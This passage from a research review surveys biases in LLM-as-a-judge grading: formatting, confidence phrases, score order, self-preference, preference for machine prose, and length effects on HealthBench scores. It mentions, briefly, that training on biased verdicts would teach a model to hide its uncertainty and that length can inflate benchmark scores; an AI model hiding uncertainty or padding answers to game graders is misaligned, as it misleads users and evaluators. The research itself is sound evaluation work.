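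The judges' preference also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions, but showed no preference in creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. A fair test of bias would therefore compare judges with people on each subject, but 60 human choices are too few for that.

Reasoning weakened the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a rubric and grading the answers in both orders raised it again, to 0.74 for Gemini and 0.73 for Claude. Soumik suggests putting all answers into the same format before grading. Software can do this by stripping headings and bold type, but that would also remove any help the formatting gives readers.

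### Expressions of uncertainty

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests the confidence effect. The researchers added common phrases to answers to factual questions, expressing either certainty ("I am confident that") or doubt ("I'm not sure, but"). They added the phrases regardless of whether the answer was correct, so the tone did not indicate correctness. The judge model graded each answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer.

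The table shows how two judges treated answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge and type of answer | Accepted when plain | Accepted with added certainty | Accepted with added doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, correct answers | 95% | 90% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B, incorrect answers | 53% | 38% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B, correct answers | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B, incorrect answers | 32% | 26% | 24% |

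An expression of doubt led the smaller judge to reject about half of the correct answers it would otherwise have accepted. The judge became less likely to accept answers in general, so it also rejected more incorrect ones. This could have looked like an improvement if the researchers had tested only incorrect answers. The larger judge changed its verdicts much less.

For most of the five judges in the study, plain answers did best, answers with an added phrase of confidence came next, and those with an added phrase of doubt did worst. So "I am sure you should lean forward" may beat "I think you should lean forward" but still lose to "Lean forward". Tripathi and colleagues found that assertive rewrites helped losing answers, but their rewrites changed the tone of a whole open-ended answer, while these researchers added a single phrase to a factual one.

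Human judges who saw similar material graded answers on correctness and ignored the phrases. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers, but their task was harder because they had to find the errors themselves in longer texts.

The researchers also added expressions of doubt to a stronger model's answers and compared them with a weaker model's. More than 30% of the judges' preferences switched to the weaker model. Training a model on such verdicts would teach it to hide its uncertainty. A fixed standard offers only partial protection. The judges in the factual test had a reference answer, which works much like a criterion written for one question, but only the larger judge mostly kept to it. Some of the added phrases come close to withdrawing the answer. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a judge might reasonably hesitate to give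 that full credit.

### Whether the overall verdict follows the criteria

A judge may score each criterion and then choose a winner on other grounds. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Benjamin Feuer and colleagues reported that judge models put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tested judges that had to score style separately from everything else. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and gave an overall verdict.

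If the overall verdict o comes from the five criterion scores f₁ to f₅, a formula of this kind should predict it:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

The researchers found the weights β that fitted each judge's verdicts best. The remainder ε is the part of a verdict that the criterion scores do not explain. The method allows a judge to use any fixed weights it likes, and a second version of the formula also allowed curves and interactions between criteria. Even so, the unexplained share of the variation in verdicts was large:

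- GPT-4o-mini: 26%
- GPT-3.5 Turbo: 45%
- QwQ-32B: 52% with reasoning and about 60% without
- DeepSeek-R1-32B: 71% with reasoning and 87% to 90% without

Unexplained variation may have causes other than bias. A judge might be inconsistent, or might weigh the criteria differently for each question, as its instructions allowed. Some of the variation may also arise because the study recorded "no preference" when software could not extract a score from a reply. But when a large share is unexplained, formatting or tone could still affect the verdict after the judge has scored the criteria.

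The judges also ranked answers in nearly the same order on different criteria, with a rank correlation above 0.93 for most pairs. Completeness and conciseness ought to conflict fairly often, so this suggests a strong halo effect. When Feuer and colleagues had the judges score each criterion separately, the raw scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed the same. They conclude that the overlap did not come simply from scoring all the criteria in one request.

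Arena-Hard Auto's published ratings don't show these problems. The benchmark converts the comparisons into ratings with the same kind of formula that comparative judgement uses for essays. The criterion scores then explained almost all of the variation in the ratings, because the conversion had removed the inconsistencies.

These results apply to judges that choose their own overall verdict, as in Soumik's study and the best-performing variant of Gunjal and colleagues' training, but not when software adds up the verdicts on each criterion.

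### One scale or many criteria

A rubric can be a single scale with a description for each score, or a list of separate criteria. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They had five judge models grade material that experts had already scored: school essays, answers about biology, an AI agent's attempts to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests.

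In the simplest method, the judge received the whole rubric in one request and returned one score. In "criteria decomposition", a model broke the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and software chose the weights that best reproduced the scores of 85 invented examples. In a third method, for rubrics that list the items an answer should contain, the judge assessed one item at a time, and the score was the sum of the results.

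The single rubric worked best. Its average error against the experts' scores was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline judges, which included a specialised grading model. Criteria decomposition consistently did worse than simpler methods. Asking about one item at a time had no consistent advantage, although Dev and colleagues think it may help smaller models or suit rubrics with many items.

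The comparison was not entirely even, because the experts had given each essay one overall score from 1 to 6. A judge with the same scale followed their procedure, while a judge with split criteria had to add up separate scores to reach the same number. The weights also came from examples that one model had written and another had graded. A list that physicians write and weight for one question might do better. More importantly, the study measured how closely the judges' scores matched the experts' and did not vary the length or style of the answers. If the experts favoured long essays, as Perelman suspected of the SAT's readers, an accurate judge would reproduce that preference. RAND's result is a good reason not to assume that more criteria make grades more accurate, but it does not show whether they make grades less sensitive to style.

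Jayarao and colleagues' results suggest when a rubric does help. They wrote rubrics for different kinds of questions and tested judges from the Qwen 3 family on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows the accuracy of the largest judge, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Kind of question | Plain instructions | Rubric | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
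| Ordinary chat | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Difficult chat | 60% | 69% | 79% |
| Safety | 84% | 95% | 88% |
| Reasoning problems | 77% | 79% | 96% |

Safety was the only area where the rubric beat reasoning. The safety rubrics describe what a proper refusal contains, which failures to penalise and when a refusal is unnecessary, and a judge cannot work out such a policy by reasoning more. But a rubric for reasoning problems does not contain the solution, so the judge still has to find it. Jayarao and colleagues' smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, did slightly worse on safety with the rubric than without it, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability to apply written criteria.

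### Predicting a verdict without the answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge's verdict can be predicted from the criterion alone, without seeing the answer. The researchers took about 43,000 criteria from HealthBench and had a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, decide whether answers from four other models met them. They then trained a simple classifier on the text of the criteria and the judge's verdicts, without showing it any questions or answers. They tested whether it could predict "met" or "not met" for criteria held back from training.

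Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because always guessing the more common verdict would have been right for 78% to 89% of criteria, depending on which model wrote the answers. The researchers therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the classifier's accuracy on "met" verdicts and on "not met" verdicts. Guessing the same verdict every time scores 0.5 on this measure, and the classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.88. It also did better than chance on a smaller set of criteria about research questions. Criteria with the verdict "not met" were longer on average and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not".

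This shows that the verdicts are predictable, but they may still be fair, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Suppose that 90% of answers about nosebleeds recommend pinching the nose, 20% mention blood thinners, and a judge records both correctly. A classifier that always predicts "met" for the first criterion and "not met" for the second will have a balanced accuracy of about 0.85, close to what the researchers found. The finding about the word "fail" may not reflect bias either. Some HealthBench criteria describe a fault and carry negative points, and if most answers avoid the fault, "not met" is usually the correct verdict.

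A verdict is biased if it stays the same when the relevant facts change. Bagaria and colleagues' first experiment could not rule out differences in difficulty, so they ran two more. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer designed to satisfy the criterion and another designed to violate it. The judge credited only the satisfying answer in 37.7% of pairs, credited only the violating answer in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the remaining 44.4%. Overall, it credited 59% of the answers designed to satisfy a criterion and 40% of those designed to violate it. Random verdicts would have given the expected result for 25% of pairs, so the judge was responding to the answers, but weakly.

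The other experiment kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another. Most of the remaining verdicts could still be correct, because the judge marked the answer as meeting neither the original criterion nor the reversed one. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". Marking an answer as meeting both is more clearly a mistake, and this happened in only 0.8% and 3.1% of cases.

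The experiment with paired answers is therefore the most informative of the three, though both the judge and the model that wrote the answers were small. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but some answers may still not have been what they intended. Repeating the experiment with a current judge and answers written by experts would show how much of the problem was due to the judge's size.

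### The order and labels of the scores

A judge model's preference for certain positions in a list of scores can decide a close grade. For example, a judge that scores 4 and 5 as equally likely, and tends to pick whichever is listed later, would give the answer a 5 when the scores run from 1 to 5 and a 4 when they run from 5 to 1.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* describes a method for measuring and removing this preference, called balanced permutation. The judge sees the five score descriptions in ten orders. Five of the orders start from 1-2-3-4-5 and move the first score to the end each time (2-3-4-5-1, then 3-4-5-1-2, and so on), and the other five do the same from 5-4-3-2-1. Each score therefore appears twice in each position. A judge that gives an answer a 4 in all ten orders will choose each position twice, so without a positional preference each position receives 20% of the choices,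 however good or bad the answers are.

When grading news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score in the last position 31% of the time and the one in the first position 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias. No single order of scores would therefore suit every judge.

Averaging an answer's ten scores cancels the preference, because each point on the scale has benefited equally from the favoured position. Compared with ten readings in one fixed order, this brought the judge's scores significantly closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never made them significantly worse. Ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced set, and three balanced orders gave about 70% of the gain. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect,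 but showing it two worked examples, one from each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third.

For five of the six judges, the positional preference was stronger with a two-level scale than with a five-level one. This matters for rubrics whose criteria allow only "met" or "not met". However, the researchers made their two-level scales by shortening longer ones and did not test criteria written for a yes-or-no verdict.

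The order of the criteria can also affect scores. When a judge scored several criteria in one request, moving a criterion within the list significantly changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Sending each criterion in its own request, as Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit does, avoids this effect.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the labels of the scores as well as their order. They replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals and left the descriptions alone. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4o changed between 16% and 23% of its scores with Roman numerals, and between 20% and 24% when the rubric listed the scores from 5 down to 1. The smaller Qwen3-8B changed up to 46% of its scores with the descending list. Most changes were small and usually had little effect on overall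 agreement with human scores. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the usual list and between 0.56 and 0.59 with the altered orders and labels.

A correlation describes a whole set of answers, so it can stay the same while many scores change, for example when some borderline answers gain a point and others lose one. Rewording a criterion can likewise change individual verdicts without changing a judge's overall agreement with a benchmark.

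Li and colleagues also gave the judges a reference answer labelled with a score. A reference labelled 5 changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark, more than any change of order or label did. But it brought most judges closer to human ratings, so many of these changes were improvements. This fits Lin's finding that an official answer helps judges more than a list of criteria. References labelled 1 to 4 were less useful and pulled several judges' scores towards the labelled score.

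These order and label effects don't directly favour long or confident answers, since both answers in a matched pair are scored with the same list, but they can change which answer wins. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* ranked four answers to each question, once with the usual order of scores and once with the balanced set. The top answer changed for 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no positional preference, chose a different winner for 21% to 38%. Ties may explain part of this, because whole-number scores will often leave several answers sharing first place, and averaging over ten orders can separate them by a fraction of a point. When answers are this close, a small bias towards length or formatting could also decide which one wins.

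## Tests of whether judges favour their own or machine-written text

A judge model may respond to who wrote an answer as well as to its length or tone. It may overrate its own answers, or those of related models, more than it overrates others. Researchers call this self-preference. It may also prefer machine-written prose in general to prose by human experts. Either bias could distort training. If a developer trains a model on grades from a closely related model, self-preference rewards the faults the two models share.

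### Criteria that a program can check

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right, since strong models often write the better one. Measuring self-preference therefore requires knowing the correct verdict for each answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two benchmarks in which a program supplies that verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems with unit tests, each of which runs the code on one input and checks the output. The researchers treated each instruction and each test as a criterion. Twelve models from five families wrote answers, then judged all the answers by reading them.

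The measure uses only criteria that an answer fails. A judge's wrong-pass rate for an author is the share of that author's failed criteria that the judge marks as met. Then:

self-preference ratio = wrong-pass rate on the judge's own answers ÷ average wrong-pass rate on answers from other model families

Suppose a judge's own answers fail 50 criteria, and the judge wrongly marks 15 of these (30%) as met. Two unrelated models fail 100 criteria each, and the judge wrongly marks 15 as met for one and 25 for the other, an average of 20%. The ratio is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. A judge that passed 30% of every model's failures would be too lenient, but its ratio would be 1.

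The table shows the ratios for six of the judges, with their accuracy on LiveCodeBench. HealthBench's medical criteria needed a different reference, described below.

| Judge | IFEval ratio | LiveCodeBench ratio | LiveCodeBench accuracy | HealthBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 77% | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 79% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 65% | 1.12 |
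| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 91% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 97% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 95% | 0.93 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong passes among the 32 criteria its answers failed, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges clearly overrated their own code. Precise, objective criteria therefore don't prevent self-preference when the judge has to determine for itself whether an answer meets them.

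### How an accurate judge gets a ratio of 20

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 (38%) of the 337 tests that its own code failed. Its average wrong-pass rate for unrelated models was 1.9%, and the ratio between the two rates is very large because the second is so small.

The effect on scores was much smaller. If GPT-5 had been as strict with its own code as with other models' code, it would have wrongly passed about 6 of its failed tests instead of 128. Those 122 extra passes, out of 5,685 tests, add about 2 percentage points to its pass rate. Llama 4 Scout wrongly passed 79% of its own failures and 68% of other models', a ratio of only 1.17. But its code failed 2,905 tests, so the same calculation adds almost 6 points, which shows that a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect on the score.

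A strong model's errors may also be harder to spot than a weak model's. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two harder groups, 7 in an easier one and 0 in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in the hardest group. The researchers also looked at only the 209 tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet's programs had failed. On these, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs 5.45 times as often as Claude's (interval 3.1 to 12.8). Difficulty evidently explains part of the ratio of 20, but probably not all of it. The second check is imperfect because the same test can expose an obvious bug in one program and a subtle bug in another.

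### Four ways to use the same criteria

Pombal and colleagues also had the nine open-weight judges grade the IFEval answers in four ways: comparing answers in pairs, stating what fraction of the criteria an answer met, giving a verdict on every criterion in one request, and giving each verdict in a separate request. Pairwise comparison produced by far the most self-preference. Giving a verdict on each criterion had no clear advantage over stating a fraction. Separate requests led to slightly more self-preference than a single request, perhaps because a judge can more easily explain away a failure in its own answer when the question is narrow. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit uses separate requests, so it may also increase self-preference.

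The judges saw the criteria in all four conditions, so the experiment compares verdict formats. It doesn't show whether judges would favour themselves more or less without criteria.

Extra reasoning made the judges more accurate but no fairer. At its default setting, Claude Sonnet graded 84% of IFEval criteria correctly and had a ratio of 0.98. With low-effort reasoning, its accuracy rose to 92% and its ratio to 1.56. This would happen if reasoning corrected more of Sonnet's errors about other models' answers than about its own.

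### Medical answers

No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the reference. Of the twelve judges, six had ratios clearly above 1 and four had ratios clearly below 1.

To measure the effect on overall scores, the researchers subtracted the committee's score for each model from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models. On this measure, Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 extra points out of 100. GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points, which could decide the order of leading models. The two Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or each other.

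These figures are less certain than those for code because they rely on a committee's majority vote, which can be wrong. GPT-5 wrote the highest-scoring answers, and if it recognised merits in them that the committee missed, it would appear to favour itself. The vote can also hide self-preference, since the committee includes a judge from every family. When the researchers left each judge's own family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

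The researchers estimated how much more likely a judge was to overrate an answer when the answer was its own, and found that this self-preference varied with the type of criterion. Measured in odds, the effect was 1.08 times as strong for negative criteria as for positive ones. It was about 2.2 times as strong for the emergency referrals theme as for criteria with no theme, and 2.1 times as strong for global health. The estimate for the communication theme was 6.5, but the interval ran from about 1.1 to 38. HealthBench also labels criteria by the quality they assess, and those labelled "communication quality" showed no extra self-preference, so the estimate for the communication theme is poor evidence that judges favour their own style.

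The effect for negative criteria is small, but it is still a concern because overrating an answer on these criteria means overlooking a fault, and rubrics often give faults little weight already.

### Committees of judges

One remedy is to let several judges vote. If five judges each wrongly pass 20% of failed criteria, and their errors are independent, the majority will wrongly pass only about 6%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will still wrongly pass 20%.

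Pombal and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 favoured its own code with a ratio of 20.15 when it judged alone, and a majority vote of five judges reduced this to 4.18. For Claude Sonnet, the ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, no judge's ratio fell by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also examined criteria that every model's answer had failed, where any verdict other than "not met" was an error. The judges' errors coincided more often than chance would predict.

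The paper attributes much of the benefit to including accurate judges, but its supporting analysis is weak. The analysis predicts the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the ratio of their joint vote, and finds that more accurate judges have higher ratios. Removing criteria on which the judges disagreed reduced self-preference, though it also removes some hard but important ones.

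Voting cannot correct a bias that all the judges share. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models' ratings of an answer's wordiness correlated with its actual length at 0.87, while human ratings correlated at 0.44. Five judges with this bias would agree with one another but still differ from people.

### Machine-written prose against expert originals

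A preference for machine-written prose would be a shared bias of this kind. Researchers at Meta announced a study of this preference in September 2026, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 were both writers and judges. The judges had no rubric and saw each pair in both orders. They preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

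The researchers then tried a standard rubric. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for creating four to six weighted criteria for each missing section, based on the rest of the paper. A judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10, and software averaged the scores. With this rubric, the model's section won 100% of the time.

The judges had often preferred machine-written sections, and with the rubric they always did. The criteria seem to be responsible. They listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so they rewarded a miniature version of the whole paper. An expert who deliberately left the details of a method out of the introduction lost points. A model given the same paper could easily satisfy the criteria, because most of them only checked whether something was mentioned. Length does not explain the result, because software deducted points from sections that were much longer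 or shorter than the original.

The researchers assumed that the expert sections were better, and did not ask people to compare them with the models' versions. *LitReview Arena* (2026) supports this assumption on a similar task, where experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by models. But a judge model gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. A lead of 400 Elo points means about ten wins for every loss. The same judge agreed moderately well with the experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, which is easier to check against a list.

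### Rubrics built to match expert writing

To address this, Meta revised the instructions for writing rubrics until sections written by human experts outscored the machine-written ones. A model saw the current instructions, the scores of the human and machine-written sections, and the judge's reasons for the worst cases, then rewrote the instructions to widen the gap in favour of the human sections. After several rounds on 32 sections from 8 papers, the researchers tested the instructions on 20 sections from 5 other papers. On average, the human sections scored 4.2 points below the machine-written ones with the initial instructions and 2.76 points above them with the best instructions, mainly because the machine-written sections' scores fell.

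The revised instructions give the most weight to staying within a section's purpose and include the line "Omission Is a Virtue". Even one detail that belongs in another section limits a score to 5 out of 10. In effect, the procedure replaced many presence criteria with absence criteria.

Such a rubric may detect machine writing instead of measuring quality. Li, Jin and colleagues told the model revising the instructions to avoid superficial signs of authorship, and they offer some evidence that it did. With GPT-5.6 as the competing writer, the human text scored 1.39 points higher for the best-written papers but only 0.37 higher for the worst. However, a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, rated the papers' quality, so this check also depends on a model's judgement.

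The researchers next trained Qwen3.5-27B on rewards from the new rubrics, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round of training, they wrote a second set of rubrics targeting the trained model's remaining faults, and later a third, which they used only for testing. The table gives scores from GPT-5.6, on a scale where the human original gets 10. For papers, it shows each writer's lowest score across the three sets of rubrics.

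| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuations of stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The trained model led the other models on two of the three tasks, but its competitors had not trained on these rubrics. After the first round of training, its score on the second set of rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0, and it recovered only when training included that set. Eight of the ten model writers also scored above the human originals on the second set. A rubric that ranks expert writing above one model's may therefore not rank it above another's.

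Training also changed the model's style in a way the rubric didn't penalise. In the stories, human sentences averaged 17 words, while the model's averaged 13 before training and 27 afterwards. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a score that software calculated from 12 features, including sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation. The model's sentences shortened to an average of 20 words, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

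Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed to have "solved the AI slop problem", and points out that the human evidence consists of 38 judgements. The researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons of sections written for their own papers, and in 19 of 20 comparisons of story continuations. These margins are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers didn't know which model had written which text, but they may have guessed, because they had designed the training and knew which faults it was meant to remove. The judgements are good preliminary evidence that training improved the writing. They provide no support for ranking the model near the experts or above other leading models, because the researchers compared it only with its untrained version.

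### Recognition, familiarity or shared mistakes

A judge might favour its own answers because it recognises them as its own. It might instead favour them because their style is familiar, in which case it should also favour similar prose by other authors. Or it might fail to spot errors that it also makes when answering. For example, a model that wrongly advises people to tilt their head back during a nosebleed will also approve of that advice when grading, whoever wrote it.

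Some evidence suggests that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The difference was smaller on HealthBench and uncertain on IFEval. This is a correlation, and a judge may be more likely to identify a program as its own if it has already assessed it as correct.

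Changing the author's name on the same text is a better test of cause. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own text an average score of 5.16 when a label correctly named them as the author, and 4.60 when it named another model. But judges normally see no such label, and without labels the study found no significant self-preference after controlling for text quality and judge strictness.

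Researchers measure how familiar a text is to a judge by how predictable it is to that judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links predictable text to self-preference. If familiarity were the only cause, the ratio should be about 1 among equally predictable answers. In the most predictable quarter, Pombal and colleagues found ratios of 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, which fit this explanation fairly well, but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, which does not. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to test it. Familiarity could also explain why GPT-5.6 and Claude preferred each other's prose to an expert's in Meta's tests. Recognition of their own text cannot explain that result. However, those tests did not separate the effect of a familiar style from that of a shared belief that a section should cover everything.

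Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of shared mistakes in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They measured how likely a judge was to choose its own answer in pairwise comparisons where that answer was worse than its competitor's. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the competitor's. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54%, and other models' wrong answers with about 34%. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own with a probability of 31%, slightly lower than for other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after correcting for the judges' preference for the substitute answers. The rest arose because judges are unreliable on questions they cannot answer themselves. The remaining preference was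 larger for some of the bigger models. It persisted when the substitute gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so sharing a final answer cannot fully explain it.

Roytburg and colleagues used older models and pairwise comparisons without rubrics, so their 10.4% does not carry over to verdicts on criteria, but their argument does apply to the ratio of 20. When GPT-5 judges its own failed programs, every problem is one it got at least partly wrong, whereas many of the other programs address problems it can solve. The ratio was still about 5 when this was partly corrected for by using the 209 tests that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet both failed. GPT-5 could still have misread a problem in a way that Claude did not, and then approved the program that matched its misreading. GPT-oss-120B's verdicts also suggest that a high ratio does not require self-recognition, because its ratio was higher for GPT-5's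 code (8.95) than for its own (5.97).

The remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting answers in a neutral style might stop a judge from recognising its own work, but the judge would still miss mistakes that it makes itself. A judge from another model family would help with mistakes that only one family makes. If all families make the same mistake, the correct answer has to come from running the code or from an expert who writes it into the criterion.

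## Length effects in medical benchmarks graded with physicians' rubrics

HealthBench, the source of the medical criteria in several of the experiments above, is also a benchmark companies use to compare their models. OpenAI, which publishes it, has measured how much scores rise with answer length, and in May 2026 it began to correct its scores for length.

### How the benchmarks score an answer

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. A group of 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the answers, with weights from −10 to 10. GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets each criterion.

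HealthBench uses Rao and Callison-Burch's formula, which subtracts penalties from the points earned, but it clips only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1, not each answer's score, so a harmful answer can score below zero and cancel points earned in other conversations. In OpenAI's chart of GPT-5 and earlier models, GPT-4o scored 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Its penalties must have cancelled nearly all the points it earned or exceeded them.

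Arora and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians. In five of the benchmark's seven themes, the model agreed with the physicians more than the average physician did. But the comparison covered only a small set of shared criteria, which describe general behaviours such as sending someone to emergency care. It gives little evidence of how well the model agrees with physicians on the thousands of criteria written for single conversations, where a long answer can raise the score most.

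Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) followed with *HealthBench Professional*, which covers clinicians' work. According to *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), the benchmark's 525 conversations come from a pool of 15,079. Physicians wrote them while testing a chatbot for clinicians, and in about a third of them the physicians were trying to make the chatbot fail. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, physicians' answers scored 43.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4's own answers scored 48.1, and answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

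Models lose points on these benchmarks mainly by leaving things out. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a medical model, examined the failures of its starting model and found far more omissions than penalties. This is consistent with the large share of HealthBench criteria that reward including specific content.

### OpenAI's adjustment

A system card is a document of test results that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns that long answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, and that developers can use length to raise scores without making a model more useful. To measure the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results. *HealthBench Professional* sets out the full procedure. For an answer with score s and a length of ℓ characters,

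adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

where c is the slope for that benchmark. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. As *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, the adjustment comes before the averaging, and only the final mean is clipped. Because the line is straight, a model's total adjustment depends only on the average length of its answers. A model that writes 500 characters on one question and 3,500 on the next receives the same adjustment as one that always writes 2,000, whichever question needed the longer answer.

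The table shows the slopes and their effect on two of OpenAI's fast "Instant" models, with all scores out of 100.

| Benchmark | Points per 500 characters | GPT-5.1 Instant, before and after | GPT-5.3 Instant, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 50.8 → 49.6 | 47.9 → 49.6 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 23.0 → 21.6 | 17.8 → 20.2 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 40.4 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.9 |
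| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 95.3 → 95.2 | 94.5 → 94.6 |

Adjusting HealthBench scores for length subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters by which a model's average answer exceeds 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.1 Instant's answers averaged 2,208 characters, so it loses 1.2 points. GPT-5.3 Instant's averaged 1,724, so it gains 1.7 points. This eliminates the older model's 2.9-point lead. On HealthBench Professional, the older model's lead falls only from 6.6 points to 4.7.

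Varying one model's verbosity gives a better estimate of the slope than comparing different models, since a stronger model may also write more. HealthBench's slope, 0.060 per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 1, is close to the 0.058 that Zhao and colleagues found on their medical benchmark. In both tests, the content of the answers changed along with their length. HealthBench's slope therefore combines points the extra text deserved with any it did not, and the adjustment removes both.

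### Models that tie before the adjustment

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model built on Google's Gemma 4 31B and applies OpenAI's formula to models from several developers. The table gives the scores without extended reasoning and the lengths that the formula implies.

| Model | Hard, before and after | Length on Hard | Professional, before and after | Length on Professional |
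|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 → 32.0 | 2,800 | 67.9 → 57.8 | 5,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 → 41.2 | 1,700 | 62.4 → 59.1 | 3,100 |
| KMed-31B | 41.9 → 25.3 | 4,100 | 50.2 → 43.1 | 4,400 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 → 18.5 | 2,600 | 37.9 → 34.2 | 3,300 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are level on HealthBench Hard before the length adjustment and 9 points apart after it. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment turns Claude's 5.6-point lead into a 1.3-point deficit. KMed-31B drops from first to third on Hard, and its gain over its base model, Gemma, shrinks from 19 points to 7.

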